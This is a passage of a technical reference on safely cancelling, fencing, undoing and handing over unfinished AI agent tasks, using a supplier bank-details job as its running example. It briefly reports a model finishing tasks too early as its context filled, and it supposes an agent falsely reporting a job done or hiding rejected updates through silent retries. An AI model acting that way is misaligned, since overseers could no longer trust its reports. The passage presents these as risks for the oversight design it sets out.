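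The cancellation receipt is the easiest of these to misread. In both MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancellation is cooperative, meaning that the receiver tries to stop and reports a change in the task's status. Under MCP, the reported status may lag behind the work itself. Zhu and Wang think this is the right design, because a remote task may be past the point where anyone can stop it, and a guarantee that it will stop would sometimes be false. The meaning of the receipt depends on how far the task had got. A proposed task can often be dropped, while a running one may already have passed credentials to other agents.

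*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) deals with those passed-on credentials by revoking everything below the cancelled permission. Its monitor refuses an action if any permission in the chain above it has gone, so a queued worker that starts up after the cancellation can do nothing. Zhu and Wang object to this blanket rule because a worker may serve two departments, and cancelling one department's permission should not end the other's work. In their scheme, the worker may continue only if a single step moves the remaining work, unchanged, to a permission that does not depend on the cancelled one.

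What they want to establish is *root-scoped quiescence*, which means that one original permission, the root, can no longer cause any new protected effect. If the accounts department's permission for the supplier job is at number 5, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. **The cut.** A permanent record retires number 5. From then on nobody can issue or extend permission under it. The record also fixes a list of every system that could receive a request under number 5, and of every message already sent between them under it.
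2. **The fences.** Each receiving system learns of the cut and sets up its own barrier, after which it refuses requests made under number 5. A request it accepted before the barrier still counts, and the system must issue a receipt for it. Each system decides what came before and after from the order of its own log, so the clocks do not have to agree.
3. **The accounting.** Every message on the list must end in exactly one way: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.

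The cut alone would not have kept the payment hold in place, because it only stops new permission from being granted. The scheduling service's request to release the hold would still have succeeded until the payment system's fence was active.

Messages between systems must be tracked separately because every system's report can be accurate while a request is still in transit. The scheduling service may report that it has no work left just after sending the request, and the payment system may report that it has received nothing just before the request arrives. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique ID and match those sent with those received, since the counts alone would still match if one message went missing and another arrived twice.

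The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that the evidence is complete and nothing remains. *Not quiescent* means that a known request or permission is still active. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting, however long, cannot change either of the last two verdicts to quiescent. In ordinary practice, by contrast, an operator who hears nothing for ten minutes assumes that the work has stopped.

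Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases. In the most useful comparison, a worker process confirmed a cancellation and then presented a change it had scheduled earlier. The change went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The system refused the change in both cases with a cut and a fence, and in two other cases that involved a restart and a program working from out-of-date information. All 17 cases went as expected. The output of a separately written checker matched every result, and the checker rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

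This tested the logic, not a real service. Everything ran locally, the "effects" were harmless entries in a file, and no MCP or A2A server was involved. The proof behind the verdicts assumes that the list of systems is complete and that every protected change passes through a fence. If the agent has a browser that nobody listed, the verdict can wrongly be "quiescent".

If an outside service cannot report what it has accepted, refuse old permission or enforce an expiry, a positive verdict is never possible, because the history looks the same whether or not a late effect is still to come. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound verdict is "indeterminate". Many e-mail providers and banks probably have these limits for at least some operations. A company can send such requests through its own gateway and put the fence there, but it then has to treat every request that has left the gateway as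 done.

### What a fence leaves behind

Neither method undoes changes that have already been made. Zhu and Wang treat a change accepted before the fence as a historical fact and leave any compensating action to a separate process with its own authorisation. The verdict "quiescent" would still be correct if the agent had already released the hold while 120 old accounts were on file.

Neither method ensures that the task gets completed, either. Santos-Grueiro's check may refuse a write and leave the task unfinished, even when the agent has a legitimate way to continue. His protected tests included 42 runs per model in which the agent could renew or correct its evidence and carry on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

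A fence also blocks the clean-up if the clean-up uses the agent's permission. Retiring number 5 does not give anyone permission under number 6, so the small program that reads the log and sends the accounts department its list needs its own permission. Somebody should issue it before the agent changes its first record.

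## In what state should an unfinished task be left?

A fence can keep late requests out of the supplier database, but it leaves 180 new records and 120 old ones behind. A clerk or program that takes over the job needs information about both the intended and current state of the records. The stopped agent's memory is an unreliable source for either, because a crash may have destroyed it and people may have changed the records since. It is safer to write down the intended result before the job starts and store it where the agent's failure can't affect it.

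### Describing the result

A *declared target state* is a written description of how a system should be, which a program can compare with the system's actual state. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of computers, depends on such descriptions. Its documentation page *Controllers* explains them with the example of a thermostat. The set temperature is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the setting.

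A Kubernetes *controller* is a program that keeps moving software toward a desired state. In an endless loop, it compares that state with the current one, makes or requests a change that reduces the difference, and reports the result. For example, when an administrator declares that a batch job should be complete, the Job controller requests enough *pods* to do the work (a pod is one or more programs that run together on one machine). Other components start the pods, and the controller marks the job finished when the work is done.

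The declaration for the supplier job could be short:

- Each of the 300 suppliers has the account number on the source list that the accounts department approved on Monday.
- Somebody or something has checked each number since it last changed.
- Payments to these suppliers stay on hold until the accounts department releases them.

It contains no steps and no order of work, so it remains correct whichever record the agent was on when it stopped.

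In the 1990s, Mark Burgess applied the same idea to the computers of a whole organisation with CFEngine, which he described in *A site configuration engine* (1995). An administrator described how each machine should be set up, and CFEngine ran on it regularly and corrected anything that had changed from that description. Burgess later developed *promise theory*, which helps to decide who maintains each part of such a description. *A static theory of promises* (2008) treats every component that can act independently as autonomous, and any cooperation between components as the result of voluntary promises. Burgess defends this as a practical engineering method, whatever one thinks about the power to compel. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies the theory to people and software that work together.

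In these terms, the supplier agent cannot promise that payments will stay on hold, because the payment system controls that. A team that writes "keep payments on hold" into the agent's instructions has assigned the promise to the wrong component. The team should check that every line of the declaration has an owner that can keep it.

### Steps that are safe to repeat

A loop that keeps correcting a system will sometimes make the same correction twice, so each correction should be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Setting a supplier's credit limit to £1,100 is idempotent, but raising it by 10% isn't, because two rises turn £1,000 into £1,210. Developers can often make a step safe to repeat by calculating the result first and then setting it.

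Even an idempotent step can do damage if somebody else makes a change between runs. Suppose supplier 40 rings to correct its account number and a clerk types the correction straight into the database. On its next pass, the loop finds that the record differs from Monday's list and puts the wrong number back. The clerk has to correct the list instead and let the loop update the record. A loop should also change only what belongs to it. Kubernetes attaches labels to pods so that the Job controller does not delete pods that another controller created. Similarly, the supplier loop should change only the bank details of the 300 suppliers on the list.

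Payments are harder to declare as a target state because a payment is an event. A company can still declare that invoice 4711 should have exactly one payment, give that payment a unique number, and look for the number in the bank's ledger before sending anything. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests agents' recovery with 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, describes the case where this matters most. The payment service makes the charge, but its reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. The ledger usually shows whether the payment went through, but if new payments take a minute to appear, an agent that looks after ten seconds will find nothing. The bank therefore still needs to check for repeated numbers itself.

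### Carrying on without the first agent's memory

A replacement for the supplier agent reads the declaration, compares all 300 records with the source list and finds 120 that differ, which are the remaining work. The replacement doesn't need to know which record the first agent changed last, or whether the doubtful update to record 181 arrived, because the comparison shows whether that record still needs updating. The comparison also finds any finished records that somebody has damaged in the meantime.

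If a built-in Kubernetes controller fails, another part of the system takes over its work, using the declared and observed states.

A checkpoint saved at record 170 would give a replacement agent the first agent's plan and notes, but they would describe the database as it was ten records earlier. Restoring the checkpoint can avoid a lot of repeated computation, but the replacement should then check the database before changing anything. That check is easy with 300 records but much harder when the work is negotiating by e-mail, where the only way to observe the current state may be to read the whole correspondence and guess what each side thinks it has agreed.

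A correction loop can also restart work that somebody meant to stop. If an operator kills a pod that the declaration still requires, a controller starts another, so the operator has to change the declaration before ending the process. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, programs may run again even in a pod that should not restart, because restarts of the supervising software and connection problems can lose state.

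It makes sense to write a separate declaration for the stop. For the supplier job, it would require that no agent has permission to change the records, payments are on hold, and the accounts department has the list of new and old records. The small clean-up program can compare the declaration with the actual state every minute and correct any differences. For instance, if the message to the accounts department doesn't arrive, the program sends it again.

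### Information missing from a declaration

Suppose the agent deliberately left supplier 92 unchanged because the letter with the new bank details looked forged. A replacement agent that has only the declaration and the database would see another record that differs from the list and enter the forger's account number. The first agent should have recorded its suspicion as an exception in the declaration, where any successor would have to deal with it.

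Promises to people are just as easy to lose track of. If the agent told supplier 15 by e-mail that its money would arrive on Thursday, the supplier database doesn't show this, and the supplier may already have promised the money to somebody else. The agent may also have caused effects that the declaration doesn't cover. For example, it may have left a spreadsheet of account numbers in a shared folder, which could still be there even when all 300 records match the list.

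*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) coordinates several language-model agents and keeps the application's data separate from a log of operations and a map of which steps depend on which. The log includes each operation's inputs and results, how to reverse it, the model's reasoning, and the alternatives considered.

One March 2025 test of planning by language models shows why a model's own context is a poor place to keep the history of an unfinished task. Friends are travelling to a wedding, and Pat has driven to the airport to collect two of them. At 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat sets out for the airport after 1 p.m., although he had arrived there at 12:40. GPT-4o made similar mistakes. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but did not allow more time for the drive.

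SagaLLM avoids this kind of error by logging completed actions in a form that later planning cannot alter. If Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive when the accident happens, only the remaining 30 minutes triple, so the journey takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. If he has already passed the accident, the plan can stay as it was. Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They tried four planning problems and report no success rates, so their study gives an example of the mistake but doesn't show how often SagaLLM prevents it. Newer models may also make the mistake less often.

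### How a saga undoes a long job

When a job stops halfway, somebody can finish it, compensate for the part already done, or hold everything where it is. The standard method for compensating comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which proposed it as a way to stop long database transactions from delaying short ones. A single transaction covering all 300 suppliers, at two seconds each, could keep other users away from the records for ten minutes. A *saga* divides the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, so other users' work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

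Chang and Geng set out the procedure with a transaction *T* for each step and a compensating transaction *C* to match:

1. Designers pair every step with its compensation: *T*₁ with *C*₁, *T*₂ with *C*₂, and so on.
2. The system carries out the steps in order. Each one takes effect completely or not at all.
3. If step *T*ⱼ fails, it leaves nothing behind, so it needs no compensation.
4. The system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁.

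A saga that fails at its fourth step therefore runs *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The supplier job shows why compensations have to run in reverse order. Its first step places the hold on payments, and the next 300 steps each change one record. If the agent stops after 180 records, the compensations restore those 180 before lifting the hold. Running them in forward order would lift the hold first, and payments could go out while the records were still a mix of old and new.

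Compensation is weaker than a database's undo within a single transaction, because other people can see each step as soon as it finishes and may act on it. If a clerk has copied a new account number from record 12 into a manual payment, restoring record 12 does not bring the money back. A compensation can also fail halfway, so it should be idempotent too. The agent must log each old account number before overwriting it so that the number can be restored. Before restoring it, the program should check that the record still contains what the agent wrote. Otherwise it may erase a later correction.

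### Where to put a step that nobody can undo

Some steps, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be undone by a later step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation e-mail. The paper's software, also called Atomix, makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the e-mail back and reports to the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the e-mail. If everything succeeds, it sends the e-mail.

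An irreversible step should therefore come after every step whose failure could be a reason to undo earlier work. The system must be able to repeat any later step until it succeeds, because undoing the work is no longer possible. In the supplier job, releasing the hold counts as irreversible because payments may leave within minutes, so it has to follow the checks on all 300 records. Marking the job as complete can come later, because the program can retry that step until it succeeds.

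A job with two irreversible steps can always stop with only one of them done. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software running on top of the tools cannot prevent this unless the tools can commit together, which ordinary e-mail servers and web services cannot do. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects took place. Designers can at least choose the less harmful order. If the company releases the hold on payments first and the e-mails then fail, 300 suppliers are paid without notice, which is less harmful than announcing the payments and then failing to release the hold.

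### Finishing, compensating or holding the supplier job

At one write every two seconds, the choices after 180 records look like this:

| Choice | Work involved | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 120 writes, about 4 minutes, then checks and release of the hold | The agent's machine failed, and people still trust the source list | A wrong list spreads to the remaining records |
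| Compensate | 180 writes to restore old numbers, about 6 minutes, then release of the hold | The source list is wrong, and the old accounts are open and genuine | Old numbers may belong to a fraudster or to a closed account |
| Hold | No change to the records, and a message to the accounts department | Nobody yet knows which numbers to trust | Invoices fall due |

The choice should depend far more on why the agent stopped than on the number of writes, even though finishing takes less time here. If the agent's machine ran out of memory, the source list is as good as it was before the crash, but if somebody found a forged letter, another 120 writes could do a lot of harm.

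Holding should be the default because it needs no new action after a crash and keeps both other choices open until the last safe date. A person should choose between the other two, and can decide differently for different records. If only three letters look suspicious, the accounts department can keep payments to those suppliers on hold and finish the rest. Once a person has approved the list, a simple program can copy the remaining 120 numbers without the agent or any other language model.

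### Is there time for another step?

The supplier agent can stop between any two records because the hold makes each gap safe. In other jobs, there are stretches where the agent can't stop safely. Suppose an agent is moving a payment service to a new server. Each step takes 40 seconds, and the agent then needs another 30 seconds to bring the service to its nearest designed stop state. If the agent's lease expires during those 70 seconds, it no longer has permission to finish the step or reach the stop state.

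The agent should therefore begin a step only if the remaining lease covers the step plus the time from there to the nearest designed stop state:

L ≥ s + r

Here L is the time left on the lease, s is the longest the step can take, and r is the longest the agent can take to get from the end of the step to the stop state. The rule was worked out for this reference and does not come from a published standard.

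In the example, s + r is 70 seconds. With 90 seconds left, the agent can take the step, which leaves 50 seconds for the 30-second route to the stop state. With 60 seconds left, the step would leave only 20 seconds, so the agent should go there immediately.

If the agent has enough time to reach a stop state when the job begins and obeys the rule at each step, it will still have enough after every step. A step that takes at most s leaves at least L − s, and the rule ensures that this is no less than r. But the lease keeps running while the model chooses the next action, so the harness must check the time just before each step. If the remaining time falls to r while the model is still choosing, the harness must start the route to a stop state without waiting for an answer.

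This test should use maximum times, not averages. If a step usually takes 40 seconds but sometimes takes 75, an agent that begins it with 90 seconds left may have only 15 seconds for a 30-second route to its stop state. A 40-second timeout sets a real maximum only if the work stops when the timeout expires, which did not happen in Joshi's harness. L should also exclude the part of the lease that message delays and clock errors may use up. The same test works for permission that expires after a number of actions. An agent with 12 actions left should not begin a step of 8 if the route to its stop state takes another 5.

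Shortening the route is often better than lengthening the lease, because a longer lease also gives a faulty agent more time to do damage. In the supplier job, the hold is in force from the start and the clean-up program has its own permission to send the list, so r is close to zero and the agent needs permission for only one more record at a time.

### The grace period in Kubernetes

Kubernetes also gives a program time to stop properly, but the countdown starts at a different point, before any clean-up command runs. According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, when somebody deletes a pod, the machine sends the pod's programs a signal called TERM, which asks them to finish. It kills whatever is still running when the grace period ends, by default after 30 seconds. Developers can add a clean-up command, called a *preStop hook*, which runs before the signal but uses the same 30 seconds.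 A hook that takes 25 seconds leaves the program 5 seconds to finish. If the hook overruns the grace period, it gets one extension of 2 seconds.

The harness can check a lease's deadline before it begins a step, but a deletion can come at any time, including the first second of a 40-second step. The grace period then has to be long enough to finish the step and reach the stop state, which takes up to 70 seconds in the server example. If the deletion came at the start of the step, Kubernetes would kill the agent after the default 30 seconds, 10 seconds before the step was complete. An administrator can set a longer period, or developers can divide the step so that the agent can safely abandon it partway through.

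The grace period is also a less reliable limit than a lease enforced by the receiving system. If the supervising program on the machine restarts during the grace period, Kubernetes begins the full period again. If an administrator forces a deletion, Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that it has stopped. The old pod may then keep running indefinitely while a new one with the same name starts work, so two agents could be working on the supplier records at once.

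Some restarts allow no clean-up. An experimental feature in version 1.35 of Kubernetes restarts every program in a pod without applying the grace period or running the hook.

### How well agent undo systems work

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on τ-bench's retail tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a failure before the action, a timeout, or a lost reply after the action had taken effect. A run counted as clean if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or unfinished compensations. Atomix had 17 clean runs out of 30. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying had 16, which is no real difference, and most other methods, including ordinary saga compensation, had at most 2.

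Checkpoints did much worse with irreversible effects. In another experiment, the researchers ran a job that included sending an e-mail and made the job fail in five ways, 100 times each. None of the 500 e-mails should have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix with the e-mail wrongly classified | 300 |
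| Atomix | 0 |

Saga compensation sent most of the unwanted e-mails because it acts only after an e-mail has gone. The checkpoint method sent them when a tool failed or timed out, because it repeated calls that had already taken effect. Atomix sent none because it held each message until the job could commit, and it still delivered all 500 valid e-mails in a matching test. Two older methods that hold back or confirm effects also sent none after the researchers adapted them to the e-mail tool, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, while Atomix needed 17.

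The row with the wrong classification matters most to a team that wants to use such a system. Someone has to specify which effects are irreversible, and a mistake there removes Atomix's protection. The protection is also lost for any tool that the agent can reach without going through Atomix. In the supplier job, releasing the hold can have irreversible effects, because payments can go out before the agent places the hold again, and the new hold won't bring them back. A developer might still reasonably label the release as reversible, since the agent can always place the hold again.

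Atomix also offers little protection yet if its own machine crashes. The prototype is a single program of about 2,000 lines, and the researchers tested its protection against duplicates after a crash only with small checks of individual functions. They don't claim that every effect will happen exactly once. To stress the methods, they chose a fault rate of 30%, far higher than most working systems would see. They also wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so commercial products might do better or worse.

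STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to agents that operate cloud services. Its *no-regression* property requires that an attempted repair not leave the service worse than before, and the agents roll back any attempt that does. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, treats this as the agents' equivalent of a rollback mechanism, and notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test installations. The property suits a cloud service because software can measure the service's health by counting errors and delays. It would be a weak guarantee for the supplier job, because if a fraudster had altered the old records, "no worse than before" would still allow paying the fraudster.

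### A clean state after every session

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so long jobs are interrupted even when nothing fails. A job that lasts for days may need many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a way to handle this in programming, modelled on the habits of human engineers. An initial agent prepares the project, then later agents each make limited progress and leave the code in a clean state, meaning that another developer could start new work without first tidying up.

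AI Engineer (2026) lists the files that carry work from one session to the next. If a user asks for a copy of the messaging program Slack, for example, the initial agent writes a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a set-up script and a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code.

The feature list declares the target state, and the tests show the current one. A new agent can run the tests, find a feature that fails and work on it. It should retest even the features flagged as passing, because a flag records only what an earlier agent believed. The progress file can hold some of the reasons that the list omits, and the repository lets the agent undo changes to the code.

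Anthropic later wrote that its harness work had raised Claude's performance well above the baseline before reaching a ceiling. A model may also respond badly to an approaching limit. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as its context window filled up. The company added resets to the harness so that work continued in a fresh context. InfoQ (2026) describes how files passed between sessions let the next agent start from a defined state. Anthropic uses the episode to warn that a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date as models improve.

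A model might react in the same way to an expiring lease and report the supplier job as finished when it had only run short of time. The harness should therefore calculate the remaining lease time itself and check whether the job is done by comparing the records with the source list.

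## What does a person need in order to take over?

When an agent stops halfway through the supplier job, somebody in accounts has to decide whether to finish it, restore the old numbers or keep payments on hold. That person was probably busy with something else and may not have thought about the job for days. A *handover* transfers an unfinished task to a person, along with its state and the responsibility for it. Much of the evidence on how people take over comes from control rooms, cars and hospitals.

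### Called in at the hardest moment

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when designers try to remove human operators from a process plant. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong. Because the plant is then behaving abnormally, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But the automation has taken away the daily practice that kept the operator skilled.

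Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gives the example of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the plant settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner again. They also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment.

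Knowledge fades as well. A clerk who changes bank details every day remembers which suppliers share an owner and which ones often send the wrong form. After two years of leaving this to an agent, the clerk may have forgotten, and a clerk hired during that time never learned it. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants whose operators had once run them by hand, because the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

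An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, more than a memory of the readings. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little information they already have.

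According to the attention studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so they can't be relied on to watch the automation all day. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that retries every rejected update without reporting the rejections could hide a failing database in the same way.

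Her advice on stopping depends on how long the process can wait. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes while a person works out what is happening, that person can handle the shutdown. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. A person can handle the supplier job, because the payment hold gives the clerk days to decide.

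Operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand briefly in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to do anything. The company could have its clerks change ten suppliers' details by hand every month, which would take a few hours and show whether the written procedure still works.

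The paper is a short argument about factories and aircraft, with few measurements of its own. A practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies it to office work, where agents do the job and a person is supposed to step in if anything goes wrong. The comparison seems sound for the knowledge and attention a person needs, though a clerk rarely needs a plant operator's fine timing.

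### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In nearly all the studies, people sat in a simulator while software drove, until a warning or a hazard required them to take control. Takeover time ran from that moment until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

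The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some drivers had far more time than others. In one study, people who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and used almost 20 seconds of it. Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what made a difference:

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
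|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Warning with sound, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 s faster |

The last two rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

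A slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. Drivers with time to spare checked their mirrors and adjusted their seating position before taking over, while some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, and they warn that accidents come from rare extreme cases, not from the average. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

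A company would learn equally little about whether its clerks understood the job by measuring how quickly they clicked "accept". Two results from the driving studies probably do apply to an office. People respond faster when they have taken over before, and they easily miss a message that appears only on a screen. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting effort into preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of warning, which seems right for clerks too.

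### Holding the wheel is not enough

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) distinguishes between touching the controls and taking over. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

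When such a car can no longer continue by itself, it follows this sequence:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, which asks the driver to take over, and shuts off any films or other entertainment on its own screens.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop while it waits for the driver.
3. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger and, if it is moving, adds something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
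4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. It has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before doing this, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure.

The driver can take over by switching the system off while in control of the steering, or by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel. Just taking hold of the wheel ends the automated driving only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or if their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. A camera can check where the driver is looking, though a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic.

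Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average. One earlier review considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues say their averages can't establish how much time is safe.

When a car will have to hand over at a known point, such as a motorway exit, it must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver never responds. A company can work out the latest time to ask for help with a stopped agent in the same way. Suppose the hold on payments is safe until 5 p.m. on Thursday. If no clerk takes over, the finance manager can arrange for urgent invoices to be paid after confirmation by telephone. This takes four hours to set up, so it has to begin by 1 p.m. If a clerk needs two hours to understand the job and act, somebody has to accept it by 11 a.m. The request should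 go out much earlier, preferably on Tuesday as soon as the agent stops.

### What hospitals found

Hospital doctors hand over their patients when their shift ends. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a standard way of doing this on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The method is called I-PASS, after its five parts:

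- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans
- **S**ynthesis by receiver, in which the doctor taking over sums up what they have heard

Each hospital measured errors for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year. A research nurse searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

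| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable harm from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as the 2.4 minutes they took before. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, said the study had established I-PASS as the "gold standard" for handing over patients.

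That is strong praise for a before-and-after study. It had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS over the same period, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. Two facts suggest that I-PASS did help. The hospitals introduced it at three different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely, and unpreventable harm stayed about the same. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and medication errors did not become less common. The two doctors also agreed on only about 70% of incidents before discussing them.

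The study's design also can't separate the effect of the form from that of the training and publicity that came with it. The junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised handovers in role play, and got feedback from senior doctors who watched them at work. There was also a poster campaign. A company that uses the form without the training can't count on 23% fewer errors.

### A handover record for the supplier job

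A handover record can use the same approach for a stopped agent. I-PASS puts the severity of the illness first, so the clerk's record should begin with how long the job can wait and what somebody has to decide. If the agent's machine crashed on Tuesday just after it sent the update for supplier 181, the record might contain:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Deadline of the safe state | Payments can stay on hold until 5 p.m. on Thursday. The first invoices fall due on Friday. |
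| Next decision | Finish the job, restore the old numbers or keep holding. The agent's machine crashed, and nobody has reported a problem with the source list. |
| Owner | The payments supervisor, until a clerk accepts the job |
| Goal | Each of the 300 suppliers has the account number on the list approved on Monday, and the accounts department then releases the hold. |
| Effects confirmed | The hold is in force and records 1 to 180 match the list. The program checked both at 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday. |
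| Effects uncertain | The update to record 181, which the agent sent without receiving a reply |
| Effects not begun | Records 182 to 300, and the release of the hold |
| Permissions still live | None for the agent. The clean-up program can read the records and send messages. |

The small clean-up program should fill in the facts from the log, the supplier database and the payment system. An effect belongs in the "confirmed" row only if the system that received it shows the change. The row should also give the time of the check, because somebody may alter the data afterwards. Once the database refuses late requests from the agent, the program can move record 181 out of the "uncertain" row by itself, just by reading the record. An e-mail that may have gone out could stay uncertain for longer.

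The declared target state gives the goal, so nobody has to reconstruct it from the agent's instructions. The agent's judgments, such as that a letter may have been forged, need to be recorded separately and clearly labeled. A model that writes the whole record as prose could easily mix these judgments with facts or get the counts wrong.

The handover record should link to the full log for anyone who wants to check it, but the log alone would not be a handover. The operators Bainbridge describes arrived early to work out from the readings what to expect, and a clerk given only a log of 180 updates would have to do all of that work. The handover record can also include a contingency plan, as I-PASS does. For example, if a supplier reports a forged letter before the clerk has decided, the clerk should leave the remaining records alone and check the source list again.

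### When responsibility moves

Sending the record doesn't transfer responsibility, since the recipient may be on holiday. Responsibility transfers when a named person confirms that they have taken over, and the stop state has to hold until then. In the meantime, the payments supervisor owns the job. The owner should always be a person, because a stopped agent can't answer calls or notice an approaching deadline.

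Acceptance could work like this:

1. The clean-up program offers the job to a clerk and sets a time for the reply. If the clerk declines or doesn't answer, the program asks the next person on the list and tells the supervisor.
2. The clerk reads the record, then sums up the state of the job, the deadline and what they intend to do.
3. The program records the acceptance and its time, and the database gives the clerk permission under a new fencing token, so neither the old agent nor a second clerk can work on the job at the same time.
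4. The supervisor sees who has accepted and stops being the owner.

An "accept" button alone would not show that the clerk is paying attention. Retyping "180 new, 120 old" isn't much better, because the clerk can copy the figures without thinking. It would be more useful to have the clerk open record 181 and enter the last four digits of its account number, which takes half a minute and requires them to look at the database. Only another person can judge whether the clerk's plan makes sense, so the supervisor might read the summary when a lot of money is at stake.

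The clerk also needs the means to carry out the decision. If only the finance director can release the hold, a clerk who accepts the job can't finish it alone, so the record should include whom to ask. The clerk needs access to the source list and the suppliers' telephone numbers too, or the name of someone who can provide it. Otherwise they may accept the job and find out only on Thursday afternoon that they can't do it.

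### When the agent only needs an answer

Often an agent needs a person only to answer a question, not to take over. If supplier 181 has sent two sets of bank details, the agent may only need a clerk to say which one is genuine. The A2A protocol has a task status for this, *input-required*. The task pauses, and the agent can attach a message explaining what it needs. Whoever gave it the task sends an answer under the same task number, and the work continues. MCP has a similar status for long-running tasks.

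The clerk has only answered a question, so responsibility for the job does not transfer. The agent may also keep its credentials while it waits, just as a machine in a category 2 stop keeps its power on while it pauses.

A2A's status doesn't by itself ensure that a person sees the question. Another agent may have assigned the task, and it might answer with a guess or leave the question unread. The status also sets no time limit for the answer. The company therefore has to decide which questions must reach a person and what happens if nobody replies.

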